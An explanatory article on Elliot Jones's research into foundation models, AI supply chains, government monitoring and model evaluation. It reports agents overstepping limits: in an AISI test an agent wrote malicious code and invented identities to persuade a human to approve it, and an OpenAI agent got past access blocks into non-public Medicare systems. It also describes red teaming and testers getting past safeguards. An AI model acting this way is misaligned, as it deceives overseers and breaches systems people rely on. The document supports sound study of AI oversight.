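# Elliot Jones on evaluating foundation models and governing AI in the UK

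## Who is Elliot Jones, and what does he mean by a foundation model?

Elliot Jones is a British technology policy researcher who writes about foundation models, also called general-purpose AI. These are AI models trained on broad data that can do many tasks. Other organisations build applications on them. Jones published his main work on them in 2023 and 2024 at the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research institute in London, while the British government was creating its first body to test advanced AI and the European Union was settling the text of its AI Act. His papers cover what a government can find out about these models, how far it can trust tests of them, and which companies and public bodies should be responsible for their faults.

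Governments took notice of the Ada Lovelace Institute's work. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) named it among the organisations whose research the new testing body would build on in its studies of social harm. The California Senate's website hosts a copy of the Ada Lovelace Institute's *foundation models in the public sector policy briefing* (2023), though that does not show that any senator acted on it.

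Jones came to AI from the study of online harms. At Demos, a London think tank, he worked on disinformation, advertising transparency and the Online Safety Bill, according to his biography at the Ada Lovelace Institute. He spent the summer of 2022 as a fellow at the Centre for the Governance of AI. At Ada he led research on digital contact tracing apps, vaccine passports and the recommendation systems of public service broadcasters before he turned to foundation models. Several of his early pieces are about software that public bodies adopted in a hurry during the pandemic, including the failed algorithm used to set A-level grades in 2020.

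His current job is less certain. In December 2025 his Bluesky profile described him as a research scientist at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the testing body's current name. Three months later, the AISI paper *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) thanked "Elliot Jones and Andrew Walters (Bank of England)" for joint work between the two organisations. Jones had probably moved into public service by then, but it is unclear which body employed him, because "Bank of England" may apply to both names or only to Walters. Directories at the AI Standards Hub and Lawfare still list him as a senior researcher at Ada, which looks out of date. What he wrote at Ada is his work and Ada's, and no later employer has endorsed it.

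The Ada Lovelace Institute studies how data and AI affect people and society. The Nuffield Foundation, a British charitable trust, set it up in 2018 and provides its core funding. The institute has no official powers.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) is part of the state and describes itself as a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), a study of weaknesses in AI governance, points out that ministers founded it in November 2023 without legislation. AISI tests advanced models and researches their risks, but it is not a regulator. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) note in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that no law obliges companies to share models with it.

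In February 2025 the government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The trade association techUK, in *The UK's AI Security Institute's Research Agenda* (2025), describes this as a stronger focus on security risks, including risks to national security. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* goes further, arguing that the change removed civil society's concerns from the institute's scope. That seems too strong, because the 2023 plan listed societal impacts as one of four areas for testing, and the institute still features a large study of how chatbots persuade people among its main work.

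### The definition and its rivals

The Ada Lovelace Institute published *What is a foundation model?* (2023) on 17 July as a guide for people working in technology policy and regulation. The evidence that Jones wrote it comes from the Hartree Centre's *AI* (2023), a public research centre's glossary that quotes a sentence from the guide under his name. The Institute's *Foundation models evidence review 2023* (2023) also lists him as the contact for its work on the subject. The guide uses "we" throughout to mean the Institute, so its positions are the Institute's as well as his.

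Jones defines foundation models as AI models "designed to produce a wide and general variety of outputs". They can stand alone or serve as the base for other products. He says they need enormous amounts of data and computing power and rely on transfer learning, in which a model applies patterns learned on one task to another. A company that wants a specialised version can fine-tune the finished model by training it further on a smaller, specialised dataset.

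The term came from researchers at Stanford University, who popularised it in 2021. Their definition, which Jones's explainer quotes, covers models trained on broad data, usually through self-supervision at scale, that people can adapt to a wide range of tasks. Self-supervision means the model learns from raw data, for instance by guessing the next word in a sentence, without a person labelling each example. The Stanford definition depends on how a developer makes the model and what others can do with it, while Jones's own depends on the breadth of its outputs. Neither sets a threshold, and his table of examples includes both GPT-4 and BERT, a fairly small language model that Google released in 2018. A legal duty on every foundation model, defined this way, would apply to both.

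He then contrasts foundation models with narrow AI, which does one job. A bank's model for predicting loan defaults, for example, cannot also chat with customers. The difference matters to a regulator because nobody can list in advance the ways a general model will help or harm people.

Generative AI means any system that produces content such as text, images or audio. The category overlaps with foundation models but isn't the same. StyleGAN, a program from the chipmaker Nvidia that generates realistic photographs of faces, is generative but has no general use. Most foundation models of 2023 grew out of large language models, which are text-based, though developers were also training some on vision or robotics. "General-purpose AI" was the closest synonym, but Jones kept it for quotations and made "foundation model" his main term. The Ada Lovelace Institute's later project page, *Evaluation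 of foundation models*, uses the same term.

He was warier of two other expressions. "Frontier model" referred to the most powerful foundation models at the time, but there was no agreed test for which models qualified, and a model would stop qualifying as better ones arrived. People sometimes used the computing power used in training as a stand-in because they could measure it. Jones warns in his explainer that this measure might become less reliable as training becomes more efficient.

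Artificial general intelligence (AGI) was even harder to define. It usually meant a system able to do any task a human can, and in 2023 he wrote that no such system existed. His sources disagreed on how capable a system had to be to qualify. Researchers at Microsoft required reasoning, planning and learning at or above human level. The international standards bodies ISO and IEC required only "a satisfactory level of performance" on a broad range of tasks in one sentence, which GPT-4 arguably met already, but the ability to do every task a human can in another.

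Jones argues that lawmakers should care about foundation models because many products can rely on the same one. A fault in that model may reach all of them, and a regulator who looks at the products one at a time may never find the source. To write rules for foundation models, the regulator first has to define them. The distinctions above suggest how a definition could go wrong. A law on "generative AI" would cover the face generator but could miss a foundation model that a firm uses only to sort job applications. A law on "frontier models" without a threshold would leave companies to decide whether it applied to them.

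The explainer gives no example of a law that failed in this way, so the argument rests on reasoning rather than actual cases. Jones calls terminology "socially constructed" and doesn't claim to have found the right vocabulary. He says where each term came from and who was using it, so that readers can notice when two people in a discussion mean different things.

### The supply chain, followed through a council chatbot

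An AI supply chain is the sequence of people and organisations that make, provide and use an AI product. Work that feeds into the model is "upstream", and whatever happens after its release is "downstream". The Ada Lovelace Institute revised its diagram of the chain in July 2024 to include affected persons, who may never use the product.

Suppose a small supplier uses a large company's model to build a chatbot for an English council's website, and the chatbot wrongly tells a low-paid tenant that she cannot get a reduction in her council tax. The error could have entered at several points.

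It may have begun in the training data. The developer or a contractor gathers and cleans billions of words, some from web pages with old benefit rules. Whoever holds that dataset could search it for outdated or private material. They could also search for data contamination, the presence of test items in the training data, which inflates a model's score. The council cannot run these searches because it does not have the data.

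Compute comes next, meaning the chips and data centres used for training. A company that rents out processors can see roughly how large a training run is, which is one reason regulators like compute as a measure, but it can't tell whether the finished model understands a particular subject, such as council tax.

The developer has the most control over the model. It can test the model before release, train it to admit uncertainty, or retrain it, and one improvement can reach every product built on the model. But the developer doesn't know the setting in which the model is used. It has probably never heard of this council's scheme, and a general test of reading comprehension will not reveal a model's errors about the scheme.

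Somebody then has to host the model, which means running it on computers that others can reach. Often the supplier sends each question to the developer or a cloud company through an application programming interface (API), a channel that lets one program use another. Customers can use the model this way, and sometimes fine-tune it, but in Jones's account they cannot fundamentally modify it. The host can correct a fault for everybody at once, but it can also change the model while the council is relying on it.

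Financial firms have already faced this problem. In the Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026), members from industry and academia describe limited insight into how models work and limited control over vendors' updates, which often come at short notice. These are the members' opinions, not the Bank's, and they concern finance, but a council's supplier would be in much the same position.

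The supplier could instead download an open model and run its own copy. It could then freeze the version, examine it and alter it as the licence allows, but the developer could no longer repair or recall that copy. Jones's 2023 explainer described image generators of similar ability that their makers had released in these two ways. Downloading has since become a more realistic option for powerful models. The AI Security Institute found that two recent open models did as well on tests of hacking skill as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier.

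At the application layer, the supplier writes the chatbot's instructions, connects it to the council's documents and decides which questions it may answer. This is the best place to catch the council tax error. The supplier and the council can test the chatbot with residents' real questions, correct an old document, or send every question about eligibility to staff. If the model has a general tendency to invent answers, they can only work around it.

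The tenant is the user. She may notice that the answer looks odd and report it, if the page offers a way, but she came to the chatbot because she did not know the rules. Her partner, who shares the bill but never saw the conversation, is an affected person. Neither can test the chatbot, but both can complain or appeal, provided they know that a machine gave the advice.

In this example, the people who know the setting are not the ones who can change the model. Jones concludes that policymakers should regulate downstream developers and hosting companies as well as the original developer. His conclusion follows, but it leaves open how to divide the duties. If every party carries some responsibility, each may blame the next, and Jones does not say in the explainer who should pay when that happens.

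It also quotes European civil society groups who wrote in 2022 that any failure in the foundation "will be present in the downstream uses". The council's case suggests that this claim is too strong, since a supplier can block the bad answer or never use the faulty ability. Jones more carefully says that a fault in the model *may* affect what others build on it.

### What the law kept and what has dated

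The explainer came out while the EU's institutions were still negotiating the AI Act, so Jones had to take his definition of "general-purpose AI" from the European Parliament's draft of May 2023. That draft described a *system* that people could adapt to uses its makers had not specifically designed it for. It separately defined a "foundation model" as an AI model trained on broad data at scale, and gave providers of such models their own duties. The final Act, adopted in 2024, kept the distinction between model and system but replaced "foundation model" with "general-purpose AI model", meaning a model that shows significant generality, can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into many downstream systems. A "general-purpose AI system" is a product based on such a model. In the council's case, the developer supplies the model and the chatbot is the system.

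So the EU chose the name that Jones had set aside, but kept most of the idea. The Act's definition mentions self-supervision at scale, the phrase from Stanford. This doesn't show that the explainer influenced the drafting, because Jones took his definitions from Stanford and the Parliament's own draft, and was reporting a debate already under way. The Act also requires developers of these models to give information to the firms that build on them, which addresses part of his concern about the chain. It creates a class "with systemic risk" for the most powerful models, and presumes that a model belongs there if its training used more than 10^25 calculations. This makes the rough measure he described for "frontier" models a legal test, which still has the weakness he had pointed out.

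British officials also moved away from his term. The government's Foundation Model Taskforce of mid-2023 had become the Frontier AI Taskforce by that autumn, and the government wrote mostly of "advanced AI" when it turned the taskforce into AISI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific review backed by many governments, uses "general-purpose AI". Researchers still use "foundation model", as the title of *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) shows. Anyone reading these documents together still has to work out how the terms relate, which was his reason for writing a guide.

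The explainer's examples are more dated than its definitions. Bing Chat and Bard now have different names, and Alexa, which the Ada Lovelace Institute listed in 2023 as a generative tool for a specific use, now runs on large language models. The bigger change is that products can now act through tools as well as produce content. The abilities Jones lists are mainly ways of producing content, such as translating, summarising, drafting emails and making images. His table includes ACT-1, an early model that could click and type in a web browser, but the explainer has no separate place in the chain for the tools a model uses to act.

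Stein measured how common such tools have become by gathering 177,436 of them from public collections between November 2024 and February 2026. All of them use the Model Context Protocol, a standard way to connect AI models to outside software. Over those 16 months, tools that change something, such as by editing a file or sending money, grew from 27% to 65% of use. The figure is based on downloads, so it doesn't measure how often AI systems called the tools, and it excludes private tools that companies build for themselves.

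This adds another supplier to the council's supply chain. If the chatbot can edit the tenant's record as well as answer her questions, a mistake can lead to an incorrect bill. The tool that made the change may come from a firm that neither the council nor the model's developer has dealt with.

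## What should government know about AI, including the AI it uses itself?

In the summer of 2023, the British government had no system for tracking AI comparable to inflation indices, which combine thousands of prices into one number, or to the public dashboards of COVID-19 data that governments built during the pandemic. Jones drew this comparison in *Keeping an eye on AI*, a paper he wrote for the Ada Lovelace Institute that July on how government could follow the development and use of the technology. His colleagues Jenny Brennan, Connor Dunlop and Andrew Strait made substantive contributions. The Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport supported the work, but the recommendations do not represent its views.

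A government without its own figures has to rely on what companies choose to publish. Jones gives the example of GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. In its technical report, OpenAI withheld the model's size, the hardware and computing power behind it, and how the company had put together the training data, citing competition and safety. Jones accepts that a company may have good reasons for secrecy, such as stopping rivals from copying its work. But he objects to the company alone making the decision, because this leaves regulators unable to assess the model or work out how to respond.

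The idea came from *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (2021), by Jess Whittlestone, then a researcher at Cambridge, and Jack Clark, who worked at the AI company Anthropic. They had already compared AI with inflation and COVID-19, and they predicted that uninformed governments would be surprised by new products and then pass hurried, imprecise laws. They proposed that officials study what an ordinary customer could see, without seeking privileged access to companies' internal information. Jones wanted government to obtain commercially sensitive information too, using the law if companies would not share it voluntarily. The proposals differ partly because Whittlestone and Clark had counted on AI researchers publishing openly, but by 2023 the leading companies were publishing less, as with GPT-4.

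Jones also borrows their distinction between measurement and monitoring. Measurement means collecting information that reduces uncertainty, and monitoring means repeating the measurement over time in a common format. A council that checks once how often its chatbot gives wrong answers about council tax has measured the error rate. If it runs the same check every month, it is monitoring, and it can see whether an update has made the chatbot worse.

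He groups the information worth collecting into five kinds:

- Inputs to a system, such as data, energy and compute.
- Facts about the data and the model, such as who developed it and how many parameters (adjustable numbers) it has.
- Development processes, such as which tests the developer ran and whether an ethics committee reviewed the project.
- Outputs and outcomes, such as the number of users or of documented accidents.
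- Externalities, meaning effects on other people or the environment, such as carbon emissions.

Some of these kinds of information are much harder to collect than others. A developer knows how many parameters its model has, but nobody has a ready figure for skill atrophy, another of Jones's externalities, in which people lose abilities because they leave the work to a machine. Jones doesn't rank the five kinds or estimate the cost of collecting them all.

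### How the information would reach government

Private groups were already collecting some of this information. The research group Epoch estimated how much compute developers had used when they did not publish the figure. Jones thought such efforts useful but fragile, because many depended on volunteers, small organisations or public information. Government could instead require developers to provide the figures. But he did not want ministers to collect everything themselves, because a sectoral regulator often knows its field better. The medicines regulator, for example, already deals with the makers of diagnostic tools, so it can judge how a new AI diagnostic tool would affect hospitals.

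Some of the channels Jones lists for regulators work before a product reaches the public. Developers can complete model cards and datasheets, which are standard documents about a model's purpose, training data and known flaws. Regulators can run a joint advice service and learn from the questions start-ups bring. A regulator can also open a sandbox, where firms test a product under supervision, sometimes with a temporary exemption from the rules. Sandboxes are expensive, and in one survey he cites, almost two thirds of the regulators interviewed had significantly underestimated the resources they would need.

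Government can also learn about AI systems in other ways after their release. Inspectors with legal powers can demand evidence that private auditors cannot get, though no regulator could inspect more than a fraction of the systems in use. Whistleblower protection helps staff report what their employer is hiding, but it depends on someone coming forward. Jones also considers paying whistleblowers, but notes that British financial regulators said in 2014 they had no evidence that rewards brought in more or better reports. An ombudsman could gather complaints from the public. The major British ombudsman schemes had budgets from the low tens of millions of pounds to around £250 million.

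Incident reporting, in which a company must tell a regulator when something goes wrong, is the most direct source of information about actual harm. Data protection law already gave companies 72 hours to report a breach. But firms may not report incidents if they fear a fine or bad publicity.

Many sectors can rely on the same foundation model. If each sector's regulator questioned the developer separately, the company would face overlapping and perhaps conflicting demands. Jones therefore suggests a central function that deals directly with developers. It would gather concerns from the regulators, look for the same fault in different sectors, put questions to the developer and share the answers. If a council's chatbot and a bank's both invented rules, the central function could notice that they used the same model. This is a good answer to the objection about duplicated reporting, as long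 as regulators send their questions through the centre.

His answer on commercial secrecy is less complete. He suggests that companies could share sensitive details with government in confidence, in return for advice on regulation, and that Parliament could compel them to do so for systems above a certain level of risk. But he says little about how officials would keep this information safe. He also acknowledges that British powers often don't apply abroad, where many of the most advanced models are developed.

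### Three pilots, and what became of them

In its March 2023 white paper on AI regulation, the government had promised central functions for monitoring risk, but the first versions were more than a year away. Jones thought this was too slow and proposed small pilots that could start at once. Pilots also partly answer the objection about cost, because government would learn what was useful before paying for a larger system.

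The first was a national public repository of harm and failures caused by AI. It would build on the AI Incident Database, a private collection of press and user reports, and add incidents that regulators knew about but the public might not. Jones cites a survey of 51 experts from AI companies, universities and civil society, 96% of whom agreed that leading labs should report safety incidents and near misses to the state.

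In the second pilot, government would regularly collect data on the use of compute and on expected demand, drawing on company accounts, import duties and export controls. In the third, it would ask companies to say when they planned to train a large new model. Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had just promised the UK early or priority access to their models, and notice of training would have warned officials even earlier. Whittlestone and Clark had suggested versions of the first two pilots in 2021, but nothing in their proposal went as far as the third, which asked companies to reveal their plans.

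It is unclear whether the UK has built any of the three as Jones described them. AISI does some of what he wanted from the third, because it examines advanced models itself. In one exercise in 2026, it ran a challenge for AI agents 122 times and found 19 unsanctioned actions, according to AAP's *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents implicated in new breaches*. One agent wrote malicious code and invented online identities to persuade a human to approve it. The government produced this information without waiting for a company to disclose it. But AISI has no legal right to see a model, and the government can't learn from testing one model that a company is about to train the next. In August 2026, *The Closing Window*, a paper on how governments could restrain advanced AI, was still calling for mandatory reports on capabilities, incidents and stocks of hardware.

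### A breach in Australia and a problem with compute

On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI agent was researching public spending on medicines in Australia. According to the AI Incident Database, it got past repeated access blocks, entered non-public areas of the statistics service for Medicare (the public health insurance scheme) and wrote files to an internal server. It is not known to have reached anyone's personal Medicare information. OpenAI told the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days later.

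Both OpenAI and the Australian government contributed to the delay. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), which draws on press reports and OpenAI's own account, reports that the company discovered the activity in mid-August. OpenAI then waited almost four weeks, while it investigated, before emailing a public inbox at Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare. It later said it should have shared its early findings sooner. Staff at the agency read the email the next day, but took four more days to alert the national cyber security agency and did not ask OpenAI for details until 22 September. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) also describes delays inside the Australian government.

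This supports Jones's argument that governments shouldn't depend on companies to decide when to speak. It also shows how little incident reporting can do by itself. If OpenAI had been required to report the breach within 72 hours of discovering it, Australia would have heard about three weeks sooner, but would still have known nothing for the first two months. To shorten that period, OpenAI would have had to monitor its agents more closely, or the agency would have had to do the same with its own servers. A central function with a permanent contact at OpenAI might have avoided the slow start in September. Other governments could have learned from a public repository that they should check their systems, but only after somebody had found the breach.

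Neither of the other two pilots would have helped, because knowing how much compute a company uses, or when it trains a model, doesn't reveal what an agent is doing on a government website.

Compute also has limits as a warning signal. Jones favoured it because officials could track it more easily than data or talent, and models trained with more compute had tended to be more capable. But he called it a promising proxy only "currently", because more specialised models, new designs or greater efficiency could make it less useful.

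Suppose government asks developers to report every training run above a fixed number of operations. Once a developer can train an equally capable model below that threshold, it no longer has to report the run. Officials could lower the threshold, but they would then receive reports on more models that pose little danger, and further efficiency gains would make the new threshold outdated too. They would do better to ask for capability test results along with the compute figure.

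### The AI inside government

In 2023 the government also knew little about the AI its own staff were using. Jones examined that use in *Foundation models in the public sector*, a review the Ada Lovelace Institute published that October. He wrote it with substantive contributions from Renate Samson, Matt Davies, Lara Groves and Andrew Strait. They searched the literature and held two roundtables, one with government teams and one with industry and civil society. They also commissioned the AI Law Consultancy, a group of barristers, to survey British law and official guidance.

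The method suited a first look at a new subject, but it could not show how common any practice was. The people consulted also included staff from Faculty, Palantir and Accenture, which sell technology or advice to government. Jones names them. Some industry representatives said that their public-sector clients saw the technology as a "magic" solution and were afraid of missing out.

Participants proposed four main uses: analysing documents such as contracts and case files, supporting decisions, answering questions from the public, and finding information scattered across departments. In one example, a model would summarise incoming cases and suggest a category for each, and a specialist would check the results. Participants knew of no live system available to large numbers of officials or to the public. Authorised use was limited to demonstrations, prototypes and proofs of concept.

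Unauthorised use had spread faster. At a staff away day, a local government leader was surprised to find that many colleagues already used ChatGPT. David Eaves of University College London compared this to when staff began using the file-sharing service Dropbox without telling their IT departments. By June 2023, central government had issued guidance telling civil servants never to put sensitive or personal information into public chatbots.

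Jones applies a classification of risks by DeepMind researchers to public services. A model could leak private data, reproduce stereotypes in official documents, or serve people badly if their first language isn't English. A chatbot could give false advice about benefits, and staff may trust a fluent answer too readily. The legal survey also found that no British law explicitly mentioned foundation models. General laws on equality and data protection still applied, but some regulators could not be sure they had the power to act, and a court might overrule them if they did.

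Jones first advises departments to start with the problem and compare a foundation model with older, better-tested tools, or with a human employee. If a department still wants one, it should write ethical standards into the tender and insist on common technical formats, so that it can change supplier later and avoid what Jones calls technical lock-in. He also recommends starting with small, low-risk pilots, involving the public and continuing to check a system after launch. Departments should publish what they use through the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, an official template for describing such tools, which would help government build the record of its own AI that it lacked. The Institute was sceptical of a state-built rival to GPT-4, for which proposals ran from £200 million to £1 billion.

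The most demanding recommendation is an independent audit of every foundation model system that government uses. Auditors would examine the developer's management, the model and the finished application separately, as proposed by the Oxford Internet Institute and the Centre for the Governance of AI. Jones concedes that this would add cost and delay, but argues that audits can prevent more expensive accidents and that government could exempt limited pilots until they went into regular use. He also says that an audit cannot settle political questions, such as whether to accept a new system for detecting welfare fraud if the audit shows that it wrongly accuses fewer people overall but more from a particular group.

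Jones later condensed this advice for council leaders in *Risk/reward*, an article for the local government magazine The MJ. The article is undated, but he appears to have written it in early 2024. He expected foundation models to reach councils mainly through software they already had, such as Microsoft Office. That makes his advice on tenders harder to follow, because a supplier can add AI to a product years after the council bought it. He also cites the Post Office scandal, in which the Post Office prosecuted branch managers on the evidence of faulty accounting software, as an example of what happens when an institution trusts a computer system over its frontline workers.

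### From prototypes to productivity claims

By 2026, governments in 35 of 36 countries used AI in at least one area, according to the OECD's *Adopting and governing AI in government* (2026). That figure covers all kinds of AI, so it isn't directly comparable with Jones's finding about foundation models. The OECD also found that few governments kept good internal records of their AI uses and that many pilots had little potential to grow.

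British councils had moved from informal use to organised trials. The Local Government Association's *Community led innovation in local government* draws on a questionnaire completed by 22 councils that piloted Minute, an AI tool for transcribing meetings. The association reports that many councils still thought it too early to put a figure on the benefits, and that they lacked money, skills and staff time.

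Two of the 2023 warnings still apply. Roundtable participants said that poor government data would produce poor results, and the Government Digital Service's *Data maturity* (2026) makes well-managed data a condition of using AI. The second warning was about lock-in, which is still a worry. One participant in a discussion reported by ai@cam (2026), a University of Cambridge programme, feared that an American company would eventually take over local government data by being "better and cheaper".

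The money at stake has grown much larger. Imogen Parker of the Ada Lovelace Institute writes that government estimates of the possible savings and productivity gains run as high as £45 billion a year and have influenced spending decisions (Parker (2026), in *Measuring up*). But she describes the evidence from large-scale use as thin.

Parker's article introduces an Institute briefing of the same name, published in May 2026. Its lead author was Sumedha Deshmukh, who worked with Matt Davies, a contributor to the 2023 review. Jones did not write it. Markson (2026) reports in *Public sector AI productivity claims 'require more robust evidence'* that Deshmukh and Davies found most studies counted time or money saved and did not examine whether services had improved. Many left out the cost of a tool over its lifetime. Parker adds that some studies asked staff to estimate how much time AI had saved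 them without letting them answer that a task had taken longer.

Deshmukh and Davies want researchers to report a range of results and to track errors and service quality. According to Digital Watch's *AI productivity claims need stronger scrutiny according to Ada Lovelace Institute’s findings*, they also want this measurement built into AI projects from the start. Jones's advice to compare AI with alternatives depends on such evidence, because a pilot that records only time saved can't show whether a simpler tool would have done the job as well.

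The Institute's research on social workers shows why measuring only the time AI saves can be misleading. Staff thought AI transcription could give them more time with the people they supported, but some managers implied they might instead increase caseloads. A study of minutes saved would show the same gain in both cases, even if the heavier caseloads led to worse care or drove social workers out of the profession.

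## What did "Under the radar?" find about tests of foundation models?

Jones's advice on public services depended on tests, because audits, pilots and regular checks only help if somebody can test a foundation model and get reliable results. He and two co-authors examined how far evaluators could do this in *Under the radar?*, published by the Ada Lovelace Institute in July 2024. They concluded that evaluations help people understand a model, but cannot by themselves establish that the model or the products built on it are safe.

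Jones wrote the report with Mahi Hardalupas and William Agnew, and Andrew Strait contributed substantively. BRAID, a British programme that brings the arts and humanities into research on responsible AI, paid for the work with money from the Arts and Humanities Research Council. The Department for Culture, Media and Sport gave further support through UK Research and Innovation, the national research funder, but the findings do not represent the department's views. Officials at the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, AISI's parent department, commented on drafts.

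"Under the radar?" is based on a literature review and interviews with 16 experts. Four of them worked for AI developers, four worked for independent evaluators, six were academics, one was a consultant and one was from a government body. According to the summary, the interviews took place between January and April 2024, but the methodology section gives December 2023 to February 2024.

Sixteen interviews can show which problems evaluators run into and why. When a developer's employee and an outside critic describe the same problem, it is probably not just one side's complaint. But the sample is too small to show how common a view is in the field. The footnotes list which interviewees supported each point, but someone missing from a list may not have brought the subject up. All 16 were experts, so the authors did not hear from members of the public affected by AI, although they criticise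 evaluators for leaving them out.

### Evaluation, audit and capability

The interviewees disagreed about what an evaluation is. Some meant only tests of the model itself, such as its answers to a fixed set of questions. Others included studies of what happens when people use it. "Under the radar?" uses the broader meaning, which would include a study of whether council staff trust a chatbot too much. But most of its evidence is about tests of the model, because developers and interviewees mainly talked about those.

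The meaning of "audit" was just as unclear. Two interviewees considered evaluation part of an audit, and two others thought the reverse. The clearest difference was that an audit can also cover the company, including how it develops its models, who makes decisions and whether it complies with the law. An auditor might use a benchmark score as one piece of evidence.

Who does the testing also matters. In a first-party evaluation, the developer tests its own model. In a second-party evaluation, a customer tests the model or hires someone to do it. In a third-party evaluation, the evaluator is outside the relationship between developer and customer, but the developer may still be paying. A consultant hired by the customer has a reason to look for faults, while one paid by the developer may be under pressure to produce a flattering result.

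To describe what a test measures, "Under the radar?" uses a framework that Lee Sharkey and colleagues at Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models, published in 2023. For example, a council might want to know whether its chatbot, which can browse the web but has no email account, could send scam emails to residents.

- *Absolute capabilities* are everything a system could do with any tools at all. Sending the emails is one of them if the chatbot could do it once somebody gave it an email account and a list of addresses.
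- *Reachable capabilities* are what it could do now or later, starting from the tools it has. If the chatbot could open an email account through its web browser, it could reach the point of sending the emails.
- *Contextual capabilities* are what it can do right now. At the moment, the chatbot can only write a scam on the screen.
- *Propensities* are what it tends to do. The developer may have trained the chatbot to refuse almost every request for a scam, even though it is able to write one.

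These distinctions affect what a council can conclude from a test. Evaluators looking for dangerous capabilities often help the model with better prompts, extra tools or fine-tuning, which the field calls capability elicitation. If the model then writes a convincing scam, they know it can, but they have learned little about how often the council's chatbot would. If it refuses a hundred ordinary requests for a scam, they have learned about its propensity, but it may still be able to write one.

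### Benchmarks and what a score leaves out

To run a benchmark, an evaluator gives the model a fixed set of questions, marks the answers and reports a score that people can compare with other models' scores. MMLU, a widely used benchmark of general knowledge, has 15,908 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects.

The Bias Benchmark for QA, or BBQ, tests for stereotypes. In one of its questions, a man and a woman are late for a board meeting, and the model has to say which of them was the secretary, with no information that settles it. Evaluators compare the probabilities the model gives to "man" and "woman". If it favours "woman" across many such questions, it is probably relying on a stereotype. If it favours neither, that is encouraging, but the same model might still rank women's job applications lower. "Under the radar?" also cites research which found that a language model can show racial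 prejudice in how it responds to dialect, which a test for openly racist statements could miss.

Benchmarks are popular because a computer can run most of them without human help and anyone can compare the scores. Some interviewees called the choice of leading benchmarks "close to arbitrary". OpenAI had used MMLU and another test, HellaSwag, for GPT-3, and other developers adopted them to compare their own models.

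Later research supports this criticism with a much larger sample. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Study identifies weaknesses in how AI systems are evaluated* (2025) describes a review of 445 benchmarks by 42 researchers, some from AISI. About half of the benchmarks didn't clearly define the abstract quality they were meant to measure, such as reasoning or harmlessness. Only 16% used statistical methods to compare models, so some of the reported differences could be due to chance. This is stronger evidence than the interviews because the researchers examined the tests themselves, but we can't tell from it how wrong any particular score is.

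Even a well-designed benchmark may have poor external validity, meaning that its results are a poor guide to what will happen in real use. One interviewee said, for example, that a model that passes the American bar exam may not be able to solve general legal problems, or even exam problems in a different format. Six of the 16 interviewees said it was hard to tell from test results how a model would perform in practice.

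Data contamination can also raise a score without making the model any better. Suppose a model's true accuracy on a benchmark is 60%, but it has memorised the answers to a fifth of the questions from its training data. It gets all of that fifth right, which adds 20 percentage points to its score, and 60% of the rest, which adds another 48. Its score is therefore 68%, and it would rank above a better model that scored 65% without having seen any of the questions. This can happen without cheating, because training datasets are so large that even the developer may struggle to prove that the test questions are not in them.

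Another weakness is prompt sensitivity, in which a small change to the wording of a question changes the answer. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested something close to this with 544 questions that are easy for people, arranged in groups of four similar ones. The best five of the 18 models tested got between 96% and 98% right on a single try. The average for those five fell to 86% when a model had to answer correctly every time, over repeated tries and related questions.

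Arithmetic explains part of that drop. A model that has a 97% chance of getting each answer right, independently of the others, will get four in a row right only about 89% of the time. The result therefore doesn't prove that rewording alone confuses the models. Kelly and colleagues also chose questions on which a failure would be surprising, so 86% isn't an estimate of how reliable these models are in everyday work. But the result supports the warning in *Under the radar?* that a single score can hide unreliable behaviour. An organisation that uses a model thousands of times a day needs to know how often it fails.

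*Under the radar?* also found that most tests of ethics and safety were about text, with far fewer about images, audio or video. This looks like a good warning, because 73% of the wrong answers in Kelly and colleagues' study involved visual perception, and giving the models more time to reason helped much less there than on text. *HumanSightBench* (2026) found similar weaknesses using 2,876 questions about images that people find easy. Both benchmarks test visual perception rather than safety, but someone who judged these models by their text scores would still overestimate how well they handle images.

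### Red teaming and the limits of a clean result

In red teaming, a method from cybersecurity, people or programs attack a system to find its flaws. AI companies have used it to look for harmful answers before a release. In one exercise at the Royal Society, 40 postgraduate students in health and climate science posed as people spreading disinformation and tried to get a model to help them. One evaluator called red teaming "very buzzy" and said clients asked for it because they thought regulators cared about it.

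Unlike a benchmark, red teaming lets the attacker respond to what the model does. This is useful because many people use chatbots in long conversations, which a fixed list of single questions doesn't test well. But each attack is different, so it is difficult to compare models or to know how much the team has missed.

Interviewees also described practical problems. Few people know both how to attack a model and how to recognise a dangerous answer in, say, biology. Their time is expensive, and the work can expose them to disturbing material. Teams whose members have similar backgrounds may overlook harms to other groups. Testers also need some idea of what to look for, which is harder with discrimination than with weapons because a biased answer can take so many forms.

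AI can do some of this work more cheaply by writing the attacks or marking the answers. But "Under the radar?" cites evidence that models tend to favour their own writing when marking, and one academic doubted that people trusted the results.

Two interviewees said that red teaming exercises were rarely large enough to give statistically significant results. Suppose an evaluator picks 300 uses of a chatbot at random and finds no failures. If the true failure rate were 1%, there would still be about a 5% chance of this result, so the evaluator can't confidently rule out a rate of around 1%, which would mean 10,000 failures in a million uses. This calculation assumes that the trials are random, but red teams deliberately look for weak points. Three hundred failed attacks by experts might be more reassuring than 300 random trials without a failure, but they can't be used to calculate a failure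 rate.

Thirteen of the 16 interviewees agreed that evaluations can show that a model is unsafe but can't prove that it is safe. Later government testing fits this view. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* draws on two years of research on more than 30 advanced systems. The government's announcement of it, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, states that testers could still get around every system's safeguards in some way. But the time they needed to find a general way past the safety rules rose about 40-fold between one generation of models and the next, from minutes to several hours. So red teaming can measure progress, although the result also depends on the team's skill.

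### Which problems can money solve?

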